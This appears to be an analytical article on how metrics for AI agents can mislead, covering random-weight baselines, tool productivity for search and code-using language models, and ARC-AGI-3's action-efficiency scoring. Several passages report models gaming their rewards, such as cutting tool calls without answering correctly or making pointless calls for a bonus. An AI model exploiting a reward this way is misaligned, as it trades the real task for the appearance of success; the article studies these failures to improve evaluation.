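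An even simpler method is to guess the weights and never improve them. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* for five small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), and two versions of driving an underpowered car up a hill. They used three sizes of neural network, the largest with two layers of four units. For each size and task, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights and ran each network for 20 episodes.

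CartPole gives 1 point for each step the pole stays up, so its whole reward is a survival bonus. More than 3% of the simplest random networks solved it, averaging above 195 out of a possible 200 points. At that rate, trying 100 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task was trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms.

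Guessing was much less successful elsewhere. On the hill-climbing task with continuous controls, the best network averaged 96.1, above the 90 needed to solve it, but fewer than one network in a thousand did that well. No network solved the other three tasks. On the pendulum, the best average was −635, far below the −140 needed to solve it.

These untrained networks differed from the random policy used for the Humanoid because they responded to what they observed, and a few happened to respond well. A high score from one of them can be a fair measure of its skill, and it shows that the task is easy. The random Humanoid policy, by contrast, earns its 4.9 points per step without any skill.

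### Judging difficulty from untrained networks

Using random networks to measure how hard a task is seems reasonable if many of them solve CartPole and none solve the pendulum task. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two such measures on tasks whose order of difficulty was already known. A simulated arm had to reach a target within 50 steps. It had either one link, 1 or 1.65 metres long, or two links with a combined length of 1.65 metres. Controlling two joints together is harder than controlling one. Each arm had a dense reward, which increased as the arm got closer to the target, and a sparse one, which was −1 at every step until the arm reached it.

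One of the measures, policy information capacity (PIC), is the amount that knowing a network's weights reduces uncertainty about its return:

$$\text{PIC}=H(R)-\text{average of }H(R\mid\text{weights}).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and $R$ is the return. A high PIC means the choice of weights strongly affects the return, which is supposed to indicate an easy task. The other measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with whether the agent behaved optimally.

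Nkhumise and colleagues calculated PIC and POIC from 10,000 random networks per task. With dense rewards, PIC was 4.01 for the short one-link arm, 4.15 for the long one and 4.20 for the two-link arm, so the hardest task appeared to be the easiest. Judged by POIC, the two-link arm also appeared easier with sparse rewards (0.00095) than with dense ones (0.00073). When they trained agents with a standard algorithm, the two-link arm took longest to learn with dense rewards, and with sparse rewards the algorithm couldn't learn it without an additional technique.

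Both measures ranked the three arms correctly when the reward was sparse. But a high PIC only means that different weights lead to different returns, all of which might be poor. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random weights mostly produce bad policies when good ones are rare, and that the measures don't account for how an agent explores during training. A plain chart of the random networks' returns was more informative. In it, two links correctly appeared harder than one, although the two one-link arms couldn't be told apart.

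### Success rates for robot arms

Research on robot manipulation, such as grasping and moving objects, relies less on return. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes success rate as the most common measure and return as also widely used in reinforcement learning. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) reports success rates on two sets of manipulation tasks and returns on HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks. The HumanoidBench returns are hard to interpret without a naive baseline, because a random policy scores 273 on crawling and 2.4 on walking, although the target is 700 for both. The study therefore subtracts the random score before comparing agents.

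A success rate avoids the survival bonus, but it depends on what counts as success. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated humanoid trained only to reach a target lunged at it at full speed and fell on arrival. A robot arm hit a cube so hard that the cube shot past its destination. The lunge counts as a success if the robot only has to touch the target for one step. The study therefore also measured how long the robot stayed at the goal. When the humanoid was trained to stay there for 32 steps, it slowed down and kept its balance.

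Return and reliability can rank trained agents differently, though the differences in recent examples are small. Huang and colleagues compared ways of combining several goals during training in one of their two simulators. Adding the rewards together at the start gave the highest task score, 0.870 against 0.865 for a method that combined them later. But the robot fell more often, in 0.34% of cases against 0.25%. Both gaps are about as large as the typical variation between training runs, and each method had only three runs, so the reversal could easily be chance.

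*RoboEval* (2025) found larger disagreements in robot manipulation, though it compared success rate with movement quality rather than with return. Across eight tasks, the model with the highest success rate led on only 33% of the other measures. In a box-packing task, the models Pi-0.5 and ACT succeeded 54% and 48% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. But Pi-0.5 moved the arm 4.6 metres on average, while ACT moved it only 1.7 metres and with about a quarter of the jerkiness. Suppose those distances cover all attempts and the reward is 1 for a success, minus a penalty for each metre moved. Any penalty above about 0.02 per metre would then put ACT ahead on return, while Pi-0.5 stayed ahead on success rate.

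## Question answering with tools: correct answers per call

A language model can look up facts with a search engine or do calculations by writing and running a short program. Each use of such a tool is a tool call. Calls take time and often cost money, so researchers score agents on how many calls they make as well as on how many questions they get right. In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that wastes the service provider's time and money by calling a tool before the user has supplied all the necessary information. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the main way of teaching models to balance success against the time and money they use.

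An obvious score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. This is a form of reward per step where each correct answer earns 1 and only tool calls count as steps. As with the simulated robots, this score can favour an agent that stops early.

### Tool productivity

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, call this score tool productivity. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $t_i$ be the number of calls the agent made on that question. Then

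$$\text{tool productivity}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_N}{t_1+t_2+\dots+t_N}.$$

This is a pooled ratio, so it doesn't have the upward bias of the mean of episode ratios.

The researchers had noticed that models trained only to answer correctly would search even on questions they could answer without searching. Their method, OTC (optimal tool calls), gives a correct answer more reward when it takes fewer calls. They tested it on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered questions using a search engine, and math versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters solved problems by running code. The search questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), which contains real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The math problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition.

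The table gives the search results for the 7-billion-parameter model. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

| Agent | NQ accuracy | Calls per question | Tool productivity | HotpotQA accuracy | Calls per question | Tool productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no search | 31.8% | 0 | – | 21.7% | 0 | – |
| RAG | 34.9% | 1 | 0.349 | 29.9% | 1 | 0.299 |
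| IRCoT | 22.4% | 10.00 | 0.022 | 13.3% | 9.98 | 0.013 |
| Search-R1, PPO | 44.9% | 3.28 | 0.136 | 38.0% | 3.74 | 0.102 |
| Search-R1, GRPO | 39.9% | 1.70 | 0.235 | 34.1% | 2.11 | 0.162 |
| OTC, PPO | 44.6% | 1.04 | 0.429 | 38.3% | 1.46 | 0.262 |
| OTC, GRPO | 44.4% | 0.99 | 0.448 | 36.6% | 1.01 | 0.364 |

RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searches once and gives the results to a model that wasn't trained to search. IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning. Search-R1 trains the model to search but rewards only correct answers. GRPO is a training algorithm, like PPO. It compares several attempts at the same question.

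With PPO, OTC cut the number of searches on NQ by 68% and lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, while tool productivity more than tripled. When two agents are this close in accuracy, tool productivity is a useful measure of how much less one of them searches. With PPO, the smaller model's accuracy on NQ fell from 40.3% to 35.5%, but its tool productivity still rose by 51%.

### Reversals in the published results

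In the table, the untrained RAG agent has 2.6 times the tool productivity of Search-R1 trained with PPO on NQ, but its accuracy is 10 points lower. The ranking also reverses on HotpotQA, where the accuracy gap is 8 points. Per hundred NQ questions, Search-R1 makes 228 more searches than RAG and gets 10 more answers right, or about 23 extra searches for each extra correct answer. Whether the extra searches are worthwhile depends on how expensive they are and how much harm a wrong answer does. Tool productivity doesn't capture this trade-off because it has no separate penalty for wrong answers.

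The mathematics results contain a weaker example. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no reinforcement learning for tool use solved 13.3% of the problems and made 1.1 calls per problem, or 12.1 correct answers per hundred calls. A model trained with ToRL, which rewards only correct answers, solved 23.3% and made 2.2 calls per problem, or 10.6 correct answers per hundred calls. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the two models solved just four and seven. On the 2025 problems, the trained model did better on both measures, as did the larger trained model in both years.

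*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) averaged results over 16 attempts at each problem, which makes its figures more reliable. On the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model that could run code but had no further training in doing so was right 5.4% of the time and averaged 0.36 calls, or 15 correct answers per hundred calls. After training, it was right 27.1% of the time with 2.01 calls, or 13.5 per hundred. The untrained model scored 10.0% without the tool, so having the tool made it less accurate, yet its tool productivity was higher than that of the trained model, which was five times as accurate. On the other three sets of problems, the trained model led on both measures.

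Tool productivity and accuracy can also rank trained agents in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues tested their models on Bamboogle, a set of questions not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with OTC and GRPO answered 25.0% of the questions correctly with 0.78 searches per question, for a tool productivity of 0.32. When trained with OTC and PPO instead, the model answered 39.1% correctly with 1.83 searches per question, for a tool productivity of 0.21.

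### Guessing at once

Suppose two agents answer multiple-choice questions with four options. The first guesses immediately. It is right 25% of the time and takes one step, so it earns 0.25 correct answers per step. The second makes four queries and then answers with 95% accuracy. It takes five steps, counting the answer, so it earns 0.95/5, or 0.19 correct answers per step.

In 100 steps, the guesser answers 100 questions and gets 25 right and 75 wrong. The careful agent answers only 20 questions but gets 19 right and 1 wrong. As in the locked room, being faster is enough only if there is always another attempt, and here somebody would also have to pick out the right answers without extra work. If there are only 100 questions, the guesser gets 25 right and the careful agent gets 95.

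One repair is to add a fixed cost to every question, such as the time needed to load it and deliver the answer. If this takes as long as $f$ steps, the careful agent scores higher when

$$\frac{0.95}{5+f}>\frac{0.25}{1+f},$$

which simplifies to $0.70f>0.30$, so $f$ must be greater than about 0.43. With a fixed cost of one step, the careful agent earns 0.158 and the guesser 0.125. This repair makes sense if the fixed cost is real. Otherwise the evaluator has to invent a number, and the number can decide the ranking. For RAG and Search-R1 with PPO on NQ, the fixed cost would have to equal about seven searches before Search-R1 came out ahead.

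The other repair is to subtract something for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 1/3, the guesser's expected reward is

$$0.25\times 1-0.75\times\tfrac13=0.$$

The careful agent still earns 0.933 per question, or 0.187 per step. In general, a penalty of $1/(k-1)$ cancels the reward for blind guessing among $k$ options. A penalty of just over 0.08 would be enough to put the careful agent ahead here. But neither amount fully protects against partial knowledge. An agent that can immediately rule out two of the four options is right half the time, and even with the 1/3 penalty it earns 0.333 per step, well above the careful agent. (The ARC-AGI-3 games take a different approach and compare an agent's number of actions with a human's.)

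Wang and colleagues don't use tool productivity itself as the training reward. In the PPO version, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer after $m$ calls earns

$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right),$$

where $c$ controls how quickly the reward falls. With $c=4$, the value they used for search, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 after one and 0.5 after four. The guesser would therefore average 0.25 and the careful agent 0.475. Even a less careful agent, right 70% of the time after four calls, would beat the guesser by 0.35 to 0.25.

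They also tried adding a reward for few calls to the reward for correctness, instead of multiplying the two. The model then learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. With the same formula, adding the rewards would give the guesser an average of 1.25 and the agent with 70% accuracy 1.20. Multiplying them prevents this because a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model makes.

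### Agents that make no calls

The fine-tuned model in the table has no tool productivity because it never searches, which would make the divisor zero. It answered 31.8% of NQ questions correctly, so a ranking by tool productivity would omit a usable agent. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model that never ran code solved 33.3% of the problems but received no tool productivity score. A model that could run code but had no reinforcement learning for it received a score, although it solved only 26.7%.

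The score is also unstable when a model makes almost no calls. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Fang and Sun trained one model with a penalty for unnecessary calls on easy problems. It answered 92.8% of problems correctly and averaged 0.02 calls per problem, which gives 46 correct answers per call. A model trained without the penalty answered 91.0% correctly with 0.83 calls per problem, which gives 1.1. The first score is about 42 times the second, although the accuracies differ by less than 2 points. Rounding also affects the score, because 0.02 could stand for anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which would put the first model's score anywhere between 37 and 62.

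Correct answers made without any calls add to the numerator but not the denominator, so the score attributes answers to a few calls that did not help produce them. Averaging the ratios across questions would be worse, because one correct answer without a call would make the average infinite.

Counting the final answer as a step keeps the denominator above zero. It reduces the 42-fold gap on GSM8K to a factor of 1.8 and removes both AIME reversals in favour of untrained models. But on NQ the fine-tuned model scores 0.318 and OTC with GRPO scores 0.223, even though OTC's accuracy is 12.6 percentage points higher. The fine-tuned model scores higher because it never searches, so, like the guesser, it has only one step to count.

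### Speed and accuracy in human decisions

Psychologists have studied this trade-off for decades. In a typical experiment, a participant watches a cloud of moving dots and decides which of two directions most of the coherent movement follows. Looking for longer improves accuracy but leaves less time for other trials. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analysed how long a participant should look in order to maximise the reward rate:

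$$\text{reward rate}=\frac{1-E}{T+D+E\,P}.$$

Here $E$ is the share of wrong answers, $T$ is the average response time, $D$ is the delay before the next trial, and $P$ is any extra delay after a mistake.

In the main model, the participant accumulates noisy evidence for one answer or the other and responds when the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes responses slower and more accurate. Someone who cared only about accuracy and had unlimited time would keep raising the threshold. But the reward rate peaks at a particular threshold, so maximising it means responding sooner and accepting more mistakes.

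Sometimes the best threshold is zero. If the dots contain no information, looking at them wastes time, so the participant should guess at once. The participant should also guess at once if the next trial starts immediately after each response, because guesses are right half the time and an unlimited number of them would earn more reward than careful looking. In practice, seeing the dots and pressing a key always take some time, so informative dots are always worth at least a brief look.

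Bogacz and colleagues' analysis includes both fixes to the guessing example. The delay between trials adds a fixed amount of time to each trial, and the best threshold rises without limit as the delay grows. They also consider a reward rate that subtracts a penalty for each error, and the best threshold rises with the penalty.

People tend to be more careful than the reward rate justifies. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, ran three experiments with moving dots and analysed data from 341 students. Only 4 of the 40 dots moved together, towards the top left or top right. The researchers told some groups to earn as many points per minute as possible and gave others no particular goal. They then fitted a version of the threshold model to each group's responses and calculated the threshold that would have maximised the group's reward rate.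 Every group set its threshold too high, though most moved closer to the best value with practice.

In the third experiment, mistakes caused no extra delay and one group had instructions to ignore them. That group was right 80.9% of the time and gave 0.444 correct answers per second. The group with no goal was right 82.3% of the time and gave 0.452, so the instructions didn't produce a higher rate. Guessing would have produced only about 0.40, even at the fastest allowed response time of 0.25 seconds, because each trial also included a second of feedback and waiting.

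The study may overstate how careful people are, because it excluded the 91 students who scored below 60%, who would have included anyone who guessed quickly throughout. Other experiments have found people closer to the optimum. For example, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, found near-optimal reward rates when participants had information from more than one sense. *Of monkeys and men*, a review, suggests that people may maximise some combination of reward rate and accuracy.

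### Whether each call helped

Some measures of efficiency look at the calls and ignore the answers. Kim and colleagues define tool efficiency as

$$\frac{C_T-C_F}{C_T+C_F},$$

where $C_T$ is the total number of calls and $C_F$ is the number of failed attempts. They intend it to reward agents for making fewer calls, but an agent with no failures scores 1 however many calls it makes. On a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, the model Mistral Large scored 0.91 and completed 34% of the tasks, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.75 and completed 38%. On a travel-planning test, Llama 3.3 scored 0.96 and completed almost nothing.

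*AT-AT* (2026), which rewrites tool descriptions to make them easier for agents to use, reports a similar result. On one group of tools, failed calls fell from 73 to 37, and the mean task reward rose because a larger share of calls succeeded. But the agent completed none of the held-out test tasks before or after the change.

A stricter measure asks whether a call made a correct answer more likely. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the marginal tool utility of call $i$ as

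$$\Delta_i=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{calls }1\text{ to }i)-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{calls }1\text{ to }i-1).$$

Their version of tool efficiency is the share of calls for which $\Delta_i$ is above 0. Measuring the probabilities would mean restarting the agent many times after every call, so they asked another language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each call had clearly helped. This gives the sign of $\Delta_i$ but not its size.

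They tried this on 25 software-repair tasks. The agents could consult server logs, developers' chat messages and a list of reported problems. For an agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge rated 52 of 79 log calls as useful but only 30 of 125 calls to the other two sources. Removing those two sources raised the agent's mean tool efficiency from 0.36 to 0.72, and it solved 9 tasks instead of 8. When the logs were removed as well, it solved 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed much the same pattern. The judge's ratings therefore seem reasonable, although a difference of a few tasks out of 25 is weak evidence.

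Here too, the models' ranking depends on the choice of average. With all three sources available, the mean of episode ratios was 0.367 for Gemini and 0.359 for GPT, but dividing all useful calls by all calls gives 0.31 for Gemini and 0.40 for GPT.

In the guessing example, the careful agent's four queries raise its chance of being right from 25% to 95%, so their marginal utilities add up to 0.70. Its tool efficiency is 1 if all four queries help and 0.75 if one returns nothing useful. The guesser makes no calls, so its tool efficiency is undefined and it can't outrank the careful agent. However, an agent that makes one query, raises its chance from 25% to 30% and then answers also has a tool efficiency of 1. It would outrank a careful agent with one unhelpful query, even though it is wrong 70% of the time.

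Summing the utilities avoids this, since the hasty agent would get 0.05 and the careful one 0.70. But an agent that already knew the answer and made no calls would get 0, so the sum measures how much the tools contributed and can't replace accuracy. The sum also requires the size of each $\Delta_i$, which the judge doesn't supply.

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, measured the benefit of tools by running a model with and without them. The model answers questions about images and can use tools to enlarge a region or read text. When they rewarded only the final outcome, the model stopped using tools altogether because any call could fail, yet its total reward kept rising. When they gave the same bonus for every correct answer that involved a tool, the model made pointless calls, such as displaying the unchanged image again, and its average accuracy fell.

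They therefore gave the bonus only on questions where tools had helped. The model first tried each question 16 times without tools. If it was right 8 times or fewer, it tried 8 more times with optional tools. A question earned the largest bonus if at least two of these attempts were correct and used a tool, and at most one was correct without using any. In the guessing example, a model would be right about 4 times in 16 without queries and 7 or 8 times in 8 with them, so the question would qualify.

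## ARC-AGI-3: levels completed against actions used

Scoring by moves in a game favours agents that make few moves, just as scoring by tool calls favours agents that make few calls. In a 2025 ARC-AGI-3 contest between game-playing programs, ranking the entries by levels completed gave nearly the opposite order to ranking them by levels completed per action. The organisers also published a score that compared each agent's moves with a human's, and its ranking matched neither of the other two.

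The contest previewed ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation makes to test how well programs learn unfamiliar tasks. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and it changes only when the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. In ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to change a symbol until it matches another one. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The only feedback on progress is that the next level appears.

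### The preview contest

Entrants had 30 days in July and August 2025 to build an agent. They could practise on three public games, and the organisers then tested the agents on three hidden ones. The aim was to complete the most levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) adds that the number of actions broke ties. The hidden games had 25 levels in total, and each agent had eight hours and at most 96,000 actions per game.

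The organisers instead scored each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human's, so an agent that needed twice as many actions was half as efficient. They then combined the level scores into a score for each game and averaged the scores for the three games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results for seven agents, and the last column below adds levels per action.

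| Agent | Type | Levels | Actions | Score | Levels per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Smart random (neural network) | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% | 0.07 |
| Blind Squirrel | Smart random (rules) | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% | 0.12 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Smart random (graph of screens) | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% | 0.04 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Smart random (rules) | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% | 0.28 |
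| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% | 0.42 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play plus language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% | 0.69 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% | 12.66 |

The three measures put the agents in these orders:

| Place | By levels | By score | By levels per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StochasticGoose | StochasticGoose | Tomas Engine |
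| 2 | Blind Squirrel | Fluxonian | Play Zero Agent |
| 3 | Explore It Till You Solve It | Blind Squirrel | Fluxonian |
| 4 | GuidedRandomAgent | Play Zero Agent | GuidedRandomAgent |
| 5 | Play Zero Agent | Tomas Engine | Blind Squirrel |
| 6 | Fluxonian | Explore It Till You Solve It | StochasticGoose |
| 7 | Tomas Engine | GuidedRandomAgent | Explore It Till You Solve It |

Excluding the two agents that tied on five levels, 18 of the other 20 pairs of agents swap places between the first ranking and the last. Blind Squirrel won second prize although Fluxonian had a higher score. This was correct under the contest's rules because Blind Squirrel had completed 13 levels and Fluxonian only 5.

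Tomas Engine crashed often and completed one level in 79 actions, which is about 180 times as many levels per action as the winner. It scored 3.70%. One of the hidden games had nine levels, and completing one of them at full human efficiency would earn a ninth of that game, or 1/27 of the total, which is also 3.70%. If Tomas Engine earned its score this way, one efficient level counted for more than GuidedRandomAgent's 11 levels or the 12 completed by Explore It Till You Solve It.

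The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the other agents. On the levels they completed, Fluxonian averaged about 40% of human efficiency, StochasticGoose a little under 20%, and GuidedRandomAgent about 5%. The score ignores actions on levels an agent never finished, whereas levels per action counts every action.

### The same agents with the same number of actions

The agents could take very different numbers of actions. Fluxonian had to call the language model GPT-4.1 before every action, so it managed only about 4,000 per game. Rudakov and colleagues, who had entered Explore It Till You Solve It, limited other agents to the same number and ran each five times. A random policy, choosing uniformly among the available actions, completed a median of 6 hidden levels, compared with 5 for Fluxonian in its single official run.

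The contest table has no such naive baseline. The random policy completed 6 levels in 12,000 actions, or 0.5 levels per 1,000 actions. That rate is slightly higher than Fluxonian's and seven times StochasticGoose's, but StochasticGoose completed three times as many levels as the random policy. The easy levels come first, so an agent usually completes fewer levels per action the longer it plays.

Rudakov and colleagues' own agent shows how large this effect can be. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 hidden levels, or 0.83 per 1,000 actions. In full eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 16. It finished one game early, so it can have used only about 200,000 actions, which gives roughly 0.08 levels per 1,000. Playing on gained it six levels and cut its rate by about nine-tenths. (It did worse in the contest because a bug made it repeat an action that restarted the level.)

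### How StochasticGoose explored

Some of the preview games accept a click on any of the 4,096 cells, and most of those clicks do nothing. StochasticGoose, an agent from the research company Tufa Labs, learned to avoid useless actions. It used a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, to predict from the current screen which keys and clicks would change it. After each action, it could compare the prediction with what happened. According to Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the agent then favoured the actions most likely to change the screen.

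In the game vc33, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. People need fewer than five actions to complete that game's first level. StochasticGoose then explored much faster, but it was still learning only which clicks had an effect, so it relied on chance to reach the solution.

ARC Prize calls this type of agent "smart random", which is easy to misread. Unlike a random policy, StochasticGoose chose its actions based on the screen and what it had learned. If only ten of the 4,096 cells respond, a random policy hits one about once in 410 clicks, while an agent that has learned which ten respond can hit one every time.

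Other smart random agents narrowed the search without predicting screen changes in this way. Blind Squirrel kept a map of the screens it had seen and dropped actions that led in circles or changed nothing. When it made progress, it trained a small network to rank actions by how close they seemed to bring it to the next success. Rudakov and colleagues' agent divided the screen into blocks of one colour, tried the blocks that looked most like buttons first, and returned to screens where it still had untried actions. With only the division into blocks added, the random policy completed five levels of vc33 and two of another public game within 4,000 actions each. The plain random policy had completed three levels across all the public games.

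ARC Prize concluded that random search worked too well on some of the preview games, so it changed both the games and the scoring.

### The 2026 scoring rule

The full benchmark came out in March 2026 with 135 games. Its score is relative human action efficiency (RHAE). The foundation sets out the rule in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, in actions, and $a_l$ the agent's number of actions. A completed level earns

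$$S_l=\min\left(\frac{h_l^2}{a_l^2},\ 1.15\right),$$

and an unfinished level earns 0. An agent that matches the human count earns 1, one that takes twice as many actions earns 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many earns 0.01. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level to earn 1.32. But the text beside it and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both put the maximum at 1.15.)

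Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the agent completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\,S_1+2\,S_2+\dots+n\,S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right).$$

The first term is a completion cap, which stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions than a human on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

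Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5 for a total of 15 (the real games have at least six levels). One agent completes every level but uses ten times as many actions as the human baseline on each. Each level earns 0.01, so the agent scores 1%. A second agent completes only levels 1 and 2, matching the human baseline on both, and scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%.

RHAE can therefore reverse the ranking by levels completed, and by a wide margin. The ranking would be reversed even without squaring, because the first agent would score 10%, half the second agent's score. To earn 20% under the actual rule, an agent that completes all five levels can use at most $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times the human number of actions.

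The level weights work in the opposite direction, because they favour agents that get further. With equal weights, the agent that stopped after level 2 would score 40%. The level weights would also have reduced Tomas Engine's score in the preview. If the one level it completed was the first of nine, it would now earn at most 1/45 of that game's score, or 0.74% overall instead of 3.70%.

Squaring each level's efficiency would have lowered StochasticGoose's score the most among the leading agents. If each agent's efficiency had been the same on every level it completed, squaring alone would have cut StochasticGoose's score from 12.58% to about 2% and Fluxonian's from 8.04% to about 3%, putting Fluxonian ahead. This comparison is rough because real efficiencies vary between levels, which makes the squared averages higher than these estimates.

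On its official leaderboard, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This saves money, since testing one language model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that completed a level at five times the human count would earn only 4% for it. But the limit can greatly reduce the number of levels completed. The slow agent in the five-level example wouldn't finish the first level. StochasticGoose would have had fewer than 25 clicks for the first level of vc33, but it needed nearly 350 to learn what was clickable.

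### Comparison with success weighted by path length

ARC Prize modelled RHAE on success weighted by path length (SPL), a measure for robots that have to find their way to a target. Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. For $N$ attempts, it is

$$\text{SPL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the target by a path twice as long as necessary earns 0.5.

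Both measures multiply success by efficiency, so an agent gains nothing by failing quickly. SPL compares the robot's route with the shortest possible one, while RHAE compares the agent's action count with that of a person who was also seeing the game for the first time. A human baseline suits a game with hidden rules, because even a perfect reasoner would have to use some actions to find out what the controls do. Unlike RHAE, SPL doesn't square the efficiency term, and it gives every attempt the same weight.

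SPL and RHAE both average ratios, like the mean of episode ratios that put the random policy ahead in the locked room, but they cap each ratio, which prevents that reversal. If the standard for that room is five steps, the learned policy scores 1 under either formula. The random policy scores 0.57 under both SPL's formula and the RHAE formula for a single level, because a one-step success counts for at most 1 under SPL and 1.15 under RHAE, instead of 5.

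ARC Prize had a similar case in mind. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds a way to do it in 2, the uncapped ratio is 10, enough to outweigh every other level. A pooled ratio, which divides all the human actions in a game by all the agent's actions, would have avoided this, but the longest levels would dominate it. Level 6 of vc33 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than 5, so wasting 10% on level 6 would outweigh any actions the agent saved on level 1.

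### Testing the games against random play

The foundation also tests each new game with random play before accepting it. It uses a first run of up to 50,000 steps to find levels that an agent could beat by accident. In a second run of up to 1,000,000 steps, random play must not beat any level after the introductory one. A third run of 1,000,000 steps covers all the levels, mainly to find crashes and other faults.

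Long runs can miss rare successes, so ARC Prize also calculates the probability that random actions lead to a win. A program builds a graph in which each point is a game state and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. It uses the graph to calculate the probability, or to put limits on it when the graph is too large to complete. A random policy must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

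Introductory levels can be easier. On the first level of ls20, a random policy wins exactly 1 time in 355, about 28 times the threshold rate. The foundation accepts that random agents will sometimes complete introductory levels, and it gives these levels the smallest weight in the score.

The threshold gives less protection the more tries an agent gets. If a try lasts 100 actions, an agent with the preview contest's 96,000 actions could make 960 tries. With a 1 in 355 chance of winning each try, it would have a 93% chance of winning at least once. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would have a 9% chance. Under the official limit of five times the human count, it would get at most a few tries.

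These checks use uniform random play, so they provide little evidence about smarter random agents. Suppose a level requires the player to click three particular cells in order, other clicks do no harm, and the level restarts after 100 clicks. A uniform random policy would win about once in 430,000 tries, so the level would easily pass the checks. But if only ten cells respond and an agent has learned which ones, clicking among those ten at random would win 99.8% of the time. Only the action limit and the squared penalty protect the benchmark from that kind of agent, by limiting how much it can gain from finding the ten cells by trial and error.

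### Objections to the squared score and the human baseline

A single RHAE score is hard to interpret. In the five-level game, a score of 4% could mean that the agent completed every level using five times the human number of actions, or that it completed only the first level using 1.3 times the human number. Publishing the number of levels completed beside the score, as the preview table did, would distinguish the two cases.

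ARC Prize squares the efficiency ratio because it considers a plain ratio too generous. An agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which would make it hard to distinguish nearly human play from much worse play. Distinguishing them is a reasonable aim, but when the score averages several levels, squaring also favours agents that are excellent on some levels and poor on others. Suppose one agent has an efficiency of 1 on one level and 0.2 on another, while a second agent has 0.65 on both. With equal weights, the second agent leads on the plain average, 0.65 to 0.60, but the first leads after squaring, 0.52 to 0.42.

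*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) points out that the rule penalises exploratory actions heavily but doesn't count internal computation at all. This might also seem unfair, because exploration is the only way to learn a game without instructions. However, the human baseline uses action counts from players' first attempts, so it already includes a normal amount of trial and error.

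The human baseline used for scoring has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second-best of ten first-time players as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 1. Someone who took 1.5 times as many actions as that player would have earned 44% for a level. One especially efficient player could also set a standard that depended partly on luck, since in at least one level an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution.

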